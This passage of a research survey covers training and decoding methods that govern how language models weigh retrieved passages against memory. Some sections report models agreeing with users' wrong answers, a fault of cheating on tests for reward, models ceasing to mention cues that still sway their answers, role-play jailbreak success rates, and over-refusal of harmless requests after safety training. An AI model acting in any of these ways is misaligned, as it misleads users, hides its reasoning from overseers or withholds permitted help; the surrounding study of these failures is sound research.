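The filter removed all the harm from random passages, but on the multi-step questions it also removed two thirds of the benefit of good ones. The researchers examined cases in which the filter had rejected a helpful passage, and about half were plain errors. In many of the others, the passage had helped the model reach the right answer without directly stating it.

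*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B for a narrower situation, in which the developers know in advance which collection of documents the model will use. Some training questions come with the document that contains the answer and several distractors, while others come with only distractors. The model is trained to give a reasoned answer that quotes the relevant document.

The control was the same model fine-tuned on questions and answers without documents, which the researchers tested both with and without documents.

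| Test set | Control, no documents | Control, with documents | RAFT without reasoning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medicine) | 59.7 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 6.4 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| Hugging Face (software) | 61.1 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub (software) | 84.9 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub (software) | 86.6 | 60.3 | 83.2 | 86.9 |

Adding documents made the control worse on four of the five sets, so learning the answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to use documents. But much of RAFT's advantage came from training answers that included reasoning. Without that reasoning, RAFT beat the better version of the control, with or without documents, only on HotpotQA and Torch Hub. A separate test gives better evidence that distractors help, since training with only the answer document usually gave worse results than adding one to three distractors.

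Models did best when 40%, 60% or 100% of training questions came with the document containing the answer, depending on the dataset. Leaving the document out forces the model to memorise the answer, which is useful here because the test questions are about the same collection of documents. On other subjects, the same training could teach a model to answer without any support. To avoid this, Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step training questions that a stronger model couldn't answer from memory.

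*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) objects that Yoran and colleagues' method and its successors treat irrelevant and partly relevant passages alike, although a model should ignore the first kind and extract something from the second. The training objective allows a model to learn this distinction, because the best prediction can differ from passage to passage, but with only 1,000 examples the model may learn a cruder rule. Newer training sets include more intermediate cases. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces half of the retrieved documents with a mixture of partly relevant and irrelevant ones. In Lee and colleagues' dataset, NoisyInstruct, some questions come with both a useful hint and a distractor, so ignoring all the added text isn't the best policy.

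*Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025) compared ways of choosing training documents across models of different sizes, and found that the gains from elaborate methods shrink dramatically as models become more powerful. Stronger models also generalised well after training on randomly selected documents. If a model can already tell whether a document is relevant, training may only need to teach it to act on that. These findings weaken the case for closely imitating a search engine's errors in training. However, recognising irrelevance doesn't help a model with false documents, because they are often highly relevant.

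### Swapping objects in an image

In *SwapMix*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2022) studied models that answer questions about photographs, such as what colour a woman's dress is, and treated the objects irrelevant to each question as context. The models receive a list of numbers for each object, so a program can replace a tennis ball with a football by swapping one list for another. During training, each irrelevant object had a 50% chance of being swapped, either for a similar kind of object or for one of the same kind with different attributes, such as another colour.

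Up to 20 swaps were made for each irrelevant object. Context reliance is the share of correctly answered questions on which at least one swap changed the answer. Effective accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly both before any swap and after every swap. The control was the same model, MCAN, trained without swaps. A second pair of models received human labels for the objects instead of an object detector's output.

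| Model | Accuracy | Context reliance | Effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, ordinary training | 70.6% | 45.1% | 38.8% |
| Detector, trained with swaps | 61.0% | 26.9% | 44.6% |
| Human labels, ordinary training | 90.3% | 16.4% | 75.5% |
| Human labels, trained with swaps | 88.1% | 11.7% | 77.8% |

When a detector described the objects, training with swaps made answers more stable but lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points. Gupta and colleagues regard effective accuracy as the better measure of understanding, because the original model used accidental associations between objects. But those associations also hold in ordinary photographs, and can help when the detector describes the relevant object poorly. Random swaps teach the model that the surroundings carry no information, which is false outside the training data. The smaller loss with human labels fits this explanation,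 since a model with an accurate description of the dress needs other clues less.

A larger pretrained model, LXMERT, lost almost no accuracy when trained with swaps (83.8% to 83.7%), and its context reliance fell from 10.1% to 7.3%. However, its pretraining data included the test images, so its results are weaker evidence of how it handles new photographs.

### Faulty procedures for agents

An agent that plans a series of tool calls can use a written procedure from a similar task as context. In *SimCRAFT*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan the analysis of satellite images, with up to two retrieved procedures in its input. A model can learn to simply copy a procedure, which fails when the procedure is for another task or names the wrong satellite. During training, the researchers therefore replaced some procedures with unrelated ones and changed details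 in others, for example from the satellite Sentinel-2 to Landsat-8. The target remained a plan that had passed automatic checks.

The control had the same training, but with intact procedures. The table shows the share of 500 test plans that succeeded and the share of tool settings that were exactly right.

| Corruption in training | Successful plans | Correct settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 73.4% |
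| Unrelated procedures | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Changed details | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Both | 83.2% | 79.6% |

Training with unrelated procedures improved the plan as a whole more than training with changed details did, but changed details improved the settings more. This suggests that the model learned to check the kind of information that training had made unreliable.

These results are for a corruption probability of 15%. Wang and colleagues also varied it.

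| Corruption probability | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful plans | 78.6% | 80.7% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 81.1% | 76.9% |

One percentage point is only five plans, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The objective should produce this overall rise and fall if most retrieved procedures are useful but some are unsuitable. The model relies on them too much when trained without corruption and too little when trained with 50% corruption.

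The test used procedures as the search returned them, without deliberate errors. It shows that corruption in training improved ordinary planning, but it doesn't measure how well the model plans when given a seriously wrong procedure. The success rates also come from comparing plans with reference plans, not from running them on real satellite images.

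## Can a model be taught when to follow its context and when to ignore it?

Suppose a training example pairs the bridge question with a page that wrongly gives 1936. If the target answer is 1931, the model learns to resist such pages, which is useful when it reads the open web. A target of 1936 teaches it to follow them, as it should when it has to apply a vetted list of corrections. Neither target teaches the model to choose between following a page and resisting it.

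To learn when to follow its context and when to ignore it, a model needs something in its input that separates the two cases, such as the relevance of the passage, the kind of source, or an instruction that names the source to use. If the passages look alike, training on a mix of targets that follow the context and targets that ignore it can only teach the model how often each occurs.

### Relevance as the signal

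Li and colleagues used relevance in their 2022 method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). This is early work on the T5 and PaLM models, which are now old. If M(x) is the original model's answer to question x without context, the fine-tuned model M′ has two kinds of target:

M′(x, c) = the context's answer, if c is relevant

M′(x, c) = M(x), if c is irrelevant or missing

The model also has to label its answer, so that a user can see where it came from.

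| Context in training | Target answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and unaltered | The true answer | From context |
| Relevant but altered | The altered answer | From context |
| Irrelevant | The original model's answer | Irrelevant context |
| None | The original model's answer | Empty context |

When the context is irrelevant, the model is trained to give its own earlier answer, even if that answer was wrong. Training it to give a true answer that it doesn't know and the passage doesn't contain would teach it that correct answers come from somewhere other than the passage.

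To make the altered passages, the researchers prompted a T5 model with examples of a "game of writing fake answers" so that it would produce a plausible false answer. For a question about where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, it generated Russia in place of Hungary. A program discarded answers that were too long or too close to the original, then replaced the original answer with the false one throughout the passage.

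The study measures controllability and robustness. Controllability is the share of altered passages for which the model's output contains more than 80% of the words in the passage's false answer. The controllability test used only questions that all five original models could answer from memory, so the passage always contradicted an answer they could give without it. Robustness is the share of irrelevant passages that contain less than half of the words in the model's answer, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model didn't take its answer from the passage. This measure doesn't check whether the answer is right, so a model could score well by inventing one.

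The control was "noisy" fine-tuning, in which the target is the true answer whether or not the passage supports it. KAFT made PaLM 540B's controllability 24 times higher than the control's and its robustness 6 times higher, with similar accuracy on ordinary passages. The control must have followed the altered passages at most about 4% of the time for a ratio of 24 to be possible, so the gap is partly due to how badly ordinary question-answering data had trained it. KAFT's robustness was 1.6 times higher than the original model's.

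Li and colleagues found that removing examples whose passages didn't support the target improved controllability, even without any altered passages. The table shows controllability for two models as the researchers removed more of these examples.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT without altered passages, rough relevance filter | 20% | 51% |
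| The same with a stricter filter | 33% | 54% |
| The same without TriviaQA, the noisiest dataset | 52% | 69% |

Using fewer altered passages mainly lowered controllability, and using fewer irrelevant ones mainly lowered robustness, so the model seems to learn the two behaviours separately. It did not memorise the false answers. Without context, PaLM 540B gave them for 0.7% of the training questions, compared with 0.6% before this training.

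KAFT teaches a model to tell whether a passage is relevant, but not whether it is true. A page that gives 1936 for the bridge is relevant, so the trained model will probably repeat the error. Training on passages with swapped names may not even teach a model to follow its context in general. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, training on altered passages made a model follow false biographies more often but did not help it write unusual endings to sayings.

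### One answer from each source

A model can also be trained to give both answers instead of choosing between them. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned an 11-billion-weight T5 model, also old now, to write one answer from the passage and one from memory. For example, if the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and the passage has been altered to say Brazil, the model is trained to answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. If the passage is random or missing, the passage answer becomes "unanswerable" and the memory answer stays "Ukraine".

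The table shows results on the same 1,365 questions with four kinds of passage. In the first column, the correct answer is "unanswerable" when the passage is random or missing.

| Passage | Passage answer correct | Memory answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Altered | 84.9% | 44.7% |
| Random | 99.5% | 30.2% |
| None | 100.0% | 31.1% |

An ordinary model trained only on original passages scored 79.3% with original passages and 66.8% with altered ones. The new training therefore made the model much better at reading passages that contradict its memory, but about one point worse on original ones. A model trained on the same mixture to give only the passage answer did equally well on altered passages (85.0%), so the improvement came from the training examples. The second answer gave the user more information.

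The training data needed both kinds of unusual passage. Without the altered passages, the model recognised only 35.6% of random passages as unanswerable. In that version of the data, the two target answers were identical whenever the passage had an answer, so the model could give both from memory. When it failed on a random passage, it always gave the same answer twice.

The memory answers partly depend on the passage. Every row uses the same questions, so answers drawn only from memory would be equally accurate in each, but their accuracy ranges from 30.2% to 74.9%. Even an altered passage can hint at the correct answer. For example, one that lists Poland and Moldova among Brazil's neighbours still points to Ukraine. Memory can also affect the answer that is supposed to come from the passage. When a passage named Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the model gave Johnny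 Depp as both answers.

Many of the correct memory answers had also appeared as answers in the fine-tuning data. On questions whose answers had not appeared during fine-tuning, accuracy without a passage was only 7.4%. Neeman and colleagues add that the altered passages may read unnaturally, which would make them easier to recognise than a false document written to mislead.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

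NoisyInstruct, the training set that Lee and colleagues built alongside their January 2026 noise benchmark, has four kinds of example:

- a question alone
- a question with a hint
- a question with a distractor
- a question with both a hint and a distractor

The hints contain background that helps with the question but doesn't state the answer. The distractors are random documents, random chats or hard negatives. A model wrote the hints and hard negatives, and the researchers filtered out hints that gave the answer away.

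The study compared three ways of training on these examples. In supervised training, the model imitates a written answer and the reference that supports it. With outcome rewards, the model writes several responses to each question, a second model judges whether the final answers are correct, and training makes the better responses more likely. The third method adds a rationale-aware reward (RARE). The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and it earns an extra reward if the judge finds that this text matches the real hint.

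The extra reward was added because a correct final answer can come from memory or luck, so rewarding the answer alone doesn't necessarily teach the model to find the hint. The table shows the harmonic mean of the benchmark's 11 scores.

| Model | Added text | Untrained | Supervised | Outcome reward | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
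| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
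| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The most striking figure, 55.5, appears to be a mistake, because the 11 scores behind it have a harmonic mean of about 44.6. Most of the remaining gain over outcome rewards comes from one reasoning dataset, BBEH-Mini, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. If it had stayed at 15.9, the harmonic mean would have been about 39.4.

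The untrained baseline is also uncertain. The study reports training the "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B, but that version scored 45.2 with random documents on the study's main benchmark before any training. If 45.2 is the right baseline, the corrected result shows no gain.

Supervised training lowered eight of the nine averages. The exception was the DeepSeek model with hard negatives, though its scores still fell on two of the three sets of questions about documents. Lee and colleagues attribute the declines to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities. That explanation would fit the size of the losses, which reached about 15 points in Qwen3-30B.

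Adding RARE to the outcome reward raised the average in every row, but for Qwen3-30B the extra gain was only 0.2 to 2.1 points. The DeepSeek model gained more. With hard negatives, its score on Musique, a set of questions that require several documents, rose from 8.1 to 30.3 with RARE, but outcome rewards alone raised it to 34.3, so the extra reward wasn't responsible for that improvement.

Training with RARE also reduced the share of responses in which distractors misled the reasoning, which supports the researchers' explanation. But it raised scores on questions without distractors too, so some of the gain probably comes from generally better reasoning. Training with the same rewards only on questions without distractors would show how much.

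### Learning from the hardest distractions

A fixed set of distractors may miss a particular model's weaknesses. In *Breaking Focus*, later retitled *Adaptive Distraction*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for additions that made a chosen model fail. One language model added text to a multiple-choice question to make a wrong option attractive, and the target model answered each new version several times. The search then added more text to the versions with the fewest correct answers, until it found one that the target model never answered correctly. A check rejected versions that changed the question's meaning or became too long.

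On one sample of questions, these additions lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 89.0% to 18.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 87.9% to 49.5%. The search keeps additions that mislead models, so these figures are a worst case and don't measure how often ordinary irrelevant text misleads a model. Telling models to focus on the essential question changed their accuracy by between −1.3 and +2.6 points.

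Training had a larger effect. The researchers collected about 1,200 pairs of answers to the altered questions, one correct and one wrong, set some pairs aside for testing, and trained three small models to prefer the correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy on altered questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |

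GPT-4o scored 56.8% on the same test without this training. Huang and colleagues argue that the small models learned to ignore distractions rather than learning new facts, because 76% to 82% of their original errors remained. Those errors must be on the unaltered questions, since Phi-3.5-mini couldn't have reached 68.0% on the altered ones if 82% of its errors there had remained.

The models could have learned a simpler rule, which is to avoid whichever option the added text favours. This would raise their scores because the added text always favoured a wrong option, but a model that followed the rule would do worse when extra text supported the right answer. The test questions came from the same search as the training questions, so scores on them can't distinguish this rule from real judgement about relevance.

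### The same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in a misleading cue, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers then train it to give that same answer y when the cue c is present. The loss is

−log p(y | x, c), with y drawn from the original model's p(y | x)

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method (BCT). Its training targets are the model's own answers, like KAFT's targets for irrelevant passages, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

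*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses this training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. One training prompt reads "I like answer A, but what do you think?", followed by 2 + 2 with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. Another version of the method trains the network's internal states, instead of its words, to match those from the clean prompt, comparing them only over the text that both prompts share at the end. In a preliminary test, copying the clean states into Gemma 2 2B raised the share of answers that avoided the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%.

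The table shows how often two models avoided a wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and their accuracy on the same questions without one.

| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided suggestion | Accuracy without it | Gemma 3 27B, avoided suggestion | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| BCT (own answers) | 89.2% | 89.1% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Own internal states | 86.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
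| GPT-3.5's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Preference training | 73.0% | 89.6% | 72.5% | 82.9% |

BCT helped Gemma by almost 12 points and Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, by about 3. Training Gemini to imitate answers from an older model, GPT-3.5, cut its ordinary accuracy by almost 24 points (see the GPT-3.5 row), so the source of the target answers matters.

A model's own answers are good targets only if it behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't by fine-tuning models to have a particular fault, then applying seven consistency methods. In the models with a sycophantic fault, the rate at which they confirmed users' wrong sums rose by an average of 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 with matching internal states, though BCT's effect varied so much between runs that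 it could be due to chance. Both methods greatly reduced another fault, cheating on tests to earn a reward.

Africa and Mani reconcile this with the Google DeepMind results by pointing out that their models' clean answers often already contained the fault. The starting point does seem to matter, since consistency methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned ones. However, Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. This leaves the model no opinion to agree with, so it is unclear how the answer would teach sycophancy.

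### Do the gains carry over to new cues?

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, to resist one kind of misleading cue. The training reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with the same cue, and by an average of 37% with other kinds of cue. The model had therefore learned more than to ignore one phrase, though much of the improvement was specific to the cue used in training.

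Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They trained the models with one cue, another person's argument for a wrong option. They then tested them on much harder questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, with that cue and five new ones, including an irrelevant fact about one option, black squares beside answers, and a wrong answer placed in the model's own earlier reply. BCT reduced the influence of the new cues on Llama 3.1 8B but not, on average, on GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to stick to the wrong earlier reply, the only cue that involved several turns of conversation.

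BCT also had the side effect of making models less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answer. The clean answers never refer to a cue, so training a model to imitate them word for word also trains it not to mention cues.

The researchers' alternative, rate matching, leaves the wording free. The model answers each prompt 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let p be the share of answers that match the cue's option when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Each answer to the prompt with the cue earns

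reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer matches the cue's option and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer earns +0.14. Training therefore lowers p towards p₀, and the reward disappears when the two are equal. The reasoning has no effect on the reward except through the final answer.

Rate matching reduced the training cue's influence less than BCT did. On the new cues, it worked as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT-OSS, and the models mentioned those cues about as often as before, or more often. It used 64 training questions instead of 2,048, but needed 16,384 sampled answers to them. But GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less often afterwards, so rewarding only final answers doesn't fully prevent the side effect.

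A less worrying possible explanation for the drop in mentions under BCT is that the model learned to resist every cue it noticed, so its remaining errors mostly involved cues it didn't notice and couldn't mention. The Llama results count against this explanation, because rate matching reduced the new cues' influence by the same amount without reducing mentions. The size of all these effects is uncertain. The models answered at most about 18% of the clean questions correctly and answered each test prompt only once, so some changed answers were probably guesses that happened to differ.

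### Is useful context still followed?

A perfectly consistent model gives the same answers with a cue as without it, so its context reliance for that cue is zero. This is right for cues that are poor evidence about the answer, such as a black square or a user's preference, but wrong for a reliable source, because the model also loses the benefit of the source's correct answers.

The sycophancy tests can't detect this loss because every suggestion in them is wrong, and neither can measuring accuracy without a suggestion. The training cue in the rate-matching study is a particular concern because it is another person's argument, which may contain a good reason to change an answer. A direct test would give the trained model arguments for both correct and wrong options, and check whether the arguments for correct options still improve its answers.

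A related experiment suggests that training on only one kind of case can make a model apply the lesson too broadly. Irpan and colleagues also used BCT to make Gemini refuse harmful requests disguised as, for example, role-play. On one test, the success rate of these attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set of such requests and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Every training example had a refusal as its target, so the model got no practice in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the problem.

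KAFT, DisentQA and NoisyInstruct include useful context in training, but they reward the model for recognising relevance, not truth. Training it to recognise truth would require passages from sources of different reliability, a visible sign of each passage's source, and the true answer as the target every time. Such training would reward the model for weighing each passage by its source's reliability, as in the bridge calculation.

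Li and colleagues suggest a simpler extension of their method, in which developers rank some sources above the model's memory and others below it. A fixed ranking would let a model reject an unreliable website, but it would not distinguish the model's guesses from facts it recalls with high confidence.

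## What can be done without retraining the model?

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, because it is too large or they can access it only through an online service. They can still change what the model reads, how it chooses each word, or which of several answers the user sees.

| Where the method acts | What it does | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Filters or reorganises the documents | Usually only text | Extra model calls for the documents |
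| During generation | Compares next-word scores with and without context | Next-word scores | A second run for every word |
| During generation | Adds the difference between two small models' scores | Next-word scores and two specially tuned small models | Two small runs for every word |
| After generation | Compares confidence in two answers | The probabilities of the answers' words | A second answer |
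| After generation | Compares the answers in writing | Only text | From about three calls to a dozen or more |

An instruction is easier to add than any of these methods, but it often isn't enough. Huang and colleagues' instructions to focus on the essential question hardly changed accuracy. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of a set of questions without context but 42.0% with misleading passages, even when the prompt told it to put the correct answer first and treat the context with scepticism. Warnings worked much better on GPT-5.5 and Claude in Jeripity Venkata's test, though the false context there was a single sentence.

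### Reorganising the documents

Yoran and colleagues' filter sets aside passages that don't support the model's answer. Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, instead break the retrieved text into short statements of fact, such as (bridge, opened in, 1931), and link them into a graph. A program then picks out chains of facts related to the question and measures how each one changes the model's uncertainty about its answer:

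change = entropy with the chain − entropy without any context

Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible words. The system keeps the chains that raise entropy by more than a set amount, on the assumption that they conflict with a mistaken memory. The model then answers from those chains.

On four datasets, this method raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 68.6% with ordinary retrieval to 78.8%. In a control with conflict-free passages, accuracy also rose slightly, from 89.9% to 93.2% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 98.3% on another. Each part of the method gave most of the benefit on its own. The graph without the entropy filter averaged 77.4% on the four datasets, and the filter without the graph averaged 76.4%.

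TruthfulRAG doesn't test whether the documents are true. A page that wrongly dates the bridge to 1936 can raise the model's uncertainty just as a correction can, and the filter would then keep the page. The stated aim is to make models follow external knowledge, so the results don't show how well the method resists false documents.

### Amplifying the context

Context-aware decoding acts while the model writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each word, once with the context and once without it, and combine the two scores for every possible next word:

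adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

With a = 0 this is ordinary generation, and larger values exaggerate whatever the context changed. Classifier-free guidance does the same for images.

In the researchers' example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an old model still answers "Two" when asked how many times Argentina has won. The calculation could look like this, using invented scores.

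| Next word | Without document | With document | Adjusted, a = 0.5 | Adjusted, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| "Three" | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The document narrows the gap between the two words' scores but doesn't close it, so ordinary generation still favours "Two", with a probability of 62%. With a = 1, "Three" becomes more likely, at 73%. If the words were "1931" and "1936", with the same scores, and the document were the false page about the bridge, the same formula would make the model abandon a correct answer, because no term in it depends on whether the document is true.

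The bridge calculation also shows that context-aware decoding can help a model that gives a good source too little weight, but makes a model that already weighs its context correctly trust it too much. If a model correctly multiplies the odds by r / (1 − r) for a source of reliability r, the method raises that multiplier to the power 1 + a. For the website that is right 90% of the time, a = 1 changes the odds of 1936 from 0.25 × 9 to 0.25 × 81, which raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.95.

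Shi and colleagues' models were of that kind. On passages with swapped names, where the passage's answer counts as correct, LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B already gave the passage's answer 73.0% of the time. It gained only 4.1 points on these passages and lost 3.0 points on unaltered ones.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on somewhat newer models, with separate questions for each combination of right and wrong sources. It also introduced an adaptive version that amplifies the context at a given word only if the context raises the probability of the model's top choice, and otherwise moves back towards memory. The shift is larger when the probabilities with and without the context differ more.

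| Model | Decoding | Memory wrong, context right | Memory right, context wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Context-aware, a = 1 | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adaptive | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Context-aware, a = 1 | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

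Amplification hurt performance even when the context was right, partly because it also exaggerates the context's effect on when the model stops writing. Qwen shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", while Llama gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage. Both counted as errors because the scoring required an exact match.

Reducing the context's weight by a fixed amount doesn't solve the problem either. With no weight on the context, Llama 3 8B answered correctly in 92% of the cases where only its memory was right and in 2% of those where only the context was. When the context had three quarters of the weight, the figures were 18% and 71%. The adaptive version does better on both kinds of case than any fixed setting could, but it still fails on at least two thirds of the false contexts. It uses confidence as a sign of truth, and a false page that states its answer plainly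 can also make a model confident.

### Turning reliance up or down with small models

A large model's own scores may change too little with the context for amplification to work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, get a stronger signal from two small models, one fine-tuned to follow the context and the other to follow its memory:

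adjusted score = large model's score + α × (context-follower's score − memory-follower's score)

A positive α makes the large model rely more on its context, and a negative α less. The method leaves the large model's weights unchanged but requires training the two small models on 7,568 examples each.

The test used questions that the large models had answered correctly, paired with contexts that supported a different answer. Scores run from 0 to 100, and following the context counts for more when the conflict is harder, for example when the subject is well known.

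| Model | Ordinary | Instruction to follow the context | Context-aware decoding | Two small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38.1 | 53.1 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42.6 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 89.3 |

Every point in these scores comes from a correct answer that the model gave up, so they measure control rather than accuracy. With α = −2, the score fell by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen. Strong steering in either direction also reduced Qwen's accuracy on a selection of MMLU tasks, from 86.5% without steering to 85.0% at α = −2 and 83.1% at α = 2.

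Models with 3 billion weights steered the 72-billion-weight model about as well as those with 7 billion, but models with 0.5 billion had little effect. The method also worked on GPT-3.5, whose provider revealed scores for only the five most likely words. The method suits applications whose sources are known to be good or bad as a group. If good and bad sources are mixed, a person or another program would still have to choose α for each document.

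### Comparing confidence with and without the document

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues tried to automate the choice between a model's answer from memory and its answer from a document. The model answers each question once with the document and once without it, and the system averages the probabilities of the words in each answer. If the answer from memory has the higher average, the system uses it.

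The two averages aren't directly comparable, because answers given with a document mostly had very high probabilities, while those from memory were spread almost evenly from low to high. A second version therefore compares percentiles. A probability of 0.85 might be high for an answer from memory while 0.95 is low for an answer with a document, in which case the system would choose the answer from memory.

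| Model | No correction | Raw probabilities | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 59.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 64.9% |

These accuracies give equal weight to cases where only the document was right and cases where only the model's memory was right. The percentile version cut the rate at which GPT-4o followed a wrong document over its own correct answer from 61% to about 21%, but raised the rate at which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document from 4% to 17%. At these rates, the correction reduces the total number of errors in such conflicts only if there are fewer than about three correct documents for every wrong one. A search engine that is usually right when it contradicts the model could easily exceed that ratio.

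Replacing answers at random until GPT-4o rejected as many correct documents gave only 57.5% accuracy, so using memory more often doesn't fully explain the gain.

Percentiles can correct confidence that is uniformly too high, but they can't help if confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. Misleading documents may make this worse. If a false page leads the model to answer 1936 with a probability of 0.97, choosing the answer with the higher raw probability will select 1936 over 1931 at 0.8.

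*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration worsened when none of ten retrieved passages was helpful and became very good when one was helpful. Confidence may therefore be least reliable where the correction is most needed. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) rated the assertiveness of answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 0 to 2. Wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher with misleading passages than with clean ones. That test had only 100 questions, and assertive wording isn't the same as a high probability.

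A passage can also make a name likely just by mentioning it. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting an answer's log-probability given the passage alone from its log-probability given the passage and the question. To choose between the model's answer from memory and its answer with retrieved passages, the rule combines this difference with the plausibility the model assigns each answer from memory. On two sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37.3 from memory, 36.3 with retrieved passages and 42.6 when the rule chose between the two. The rule can't help when both answers are wrong.

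### Writing out the conflict

Comparing answers in writing needs no probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, have the model work through five steps, which they call context-driven decomposition:

1. State the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
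4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and check it against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The context is already in the prompt when the model gives its remembered answer, so that answer is less separate from the context than in ClashEval, where the model answers once without the document.

The researchers tested the method on Epi-Scale, which has 2,250 questions, each with its original context and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the contexts by swapping a name, shifting a date, or adding a logical contradiction or distracting evidence. The table shows the same model's accuracy with the altered contexts.

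| Method | Name swapped | Contradiction | Date shifted | Distractor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
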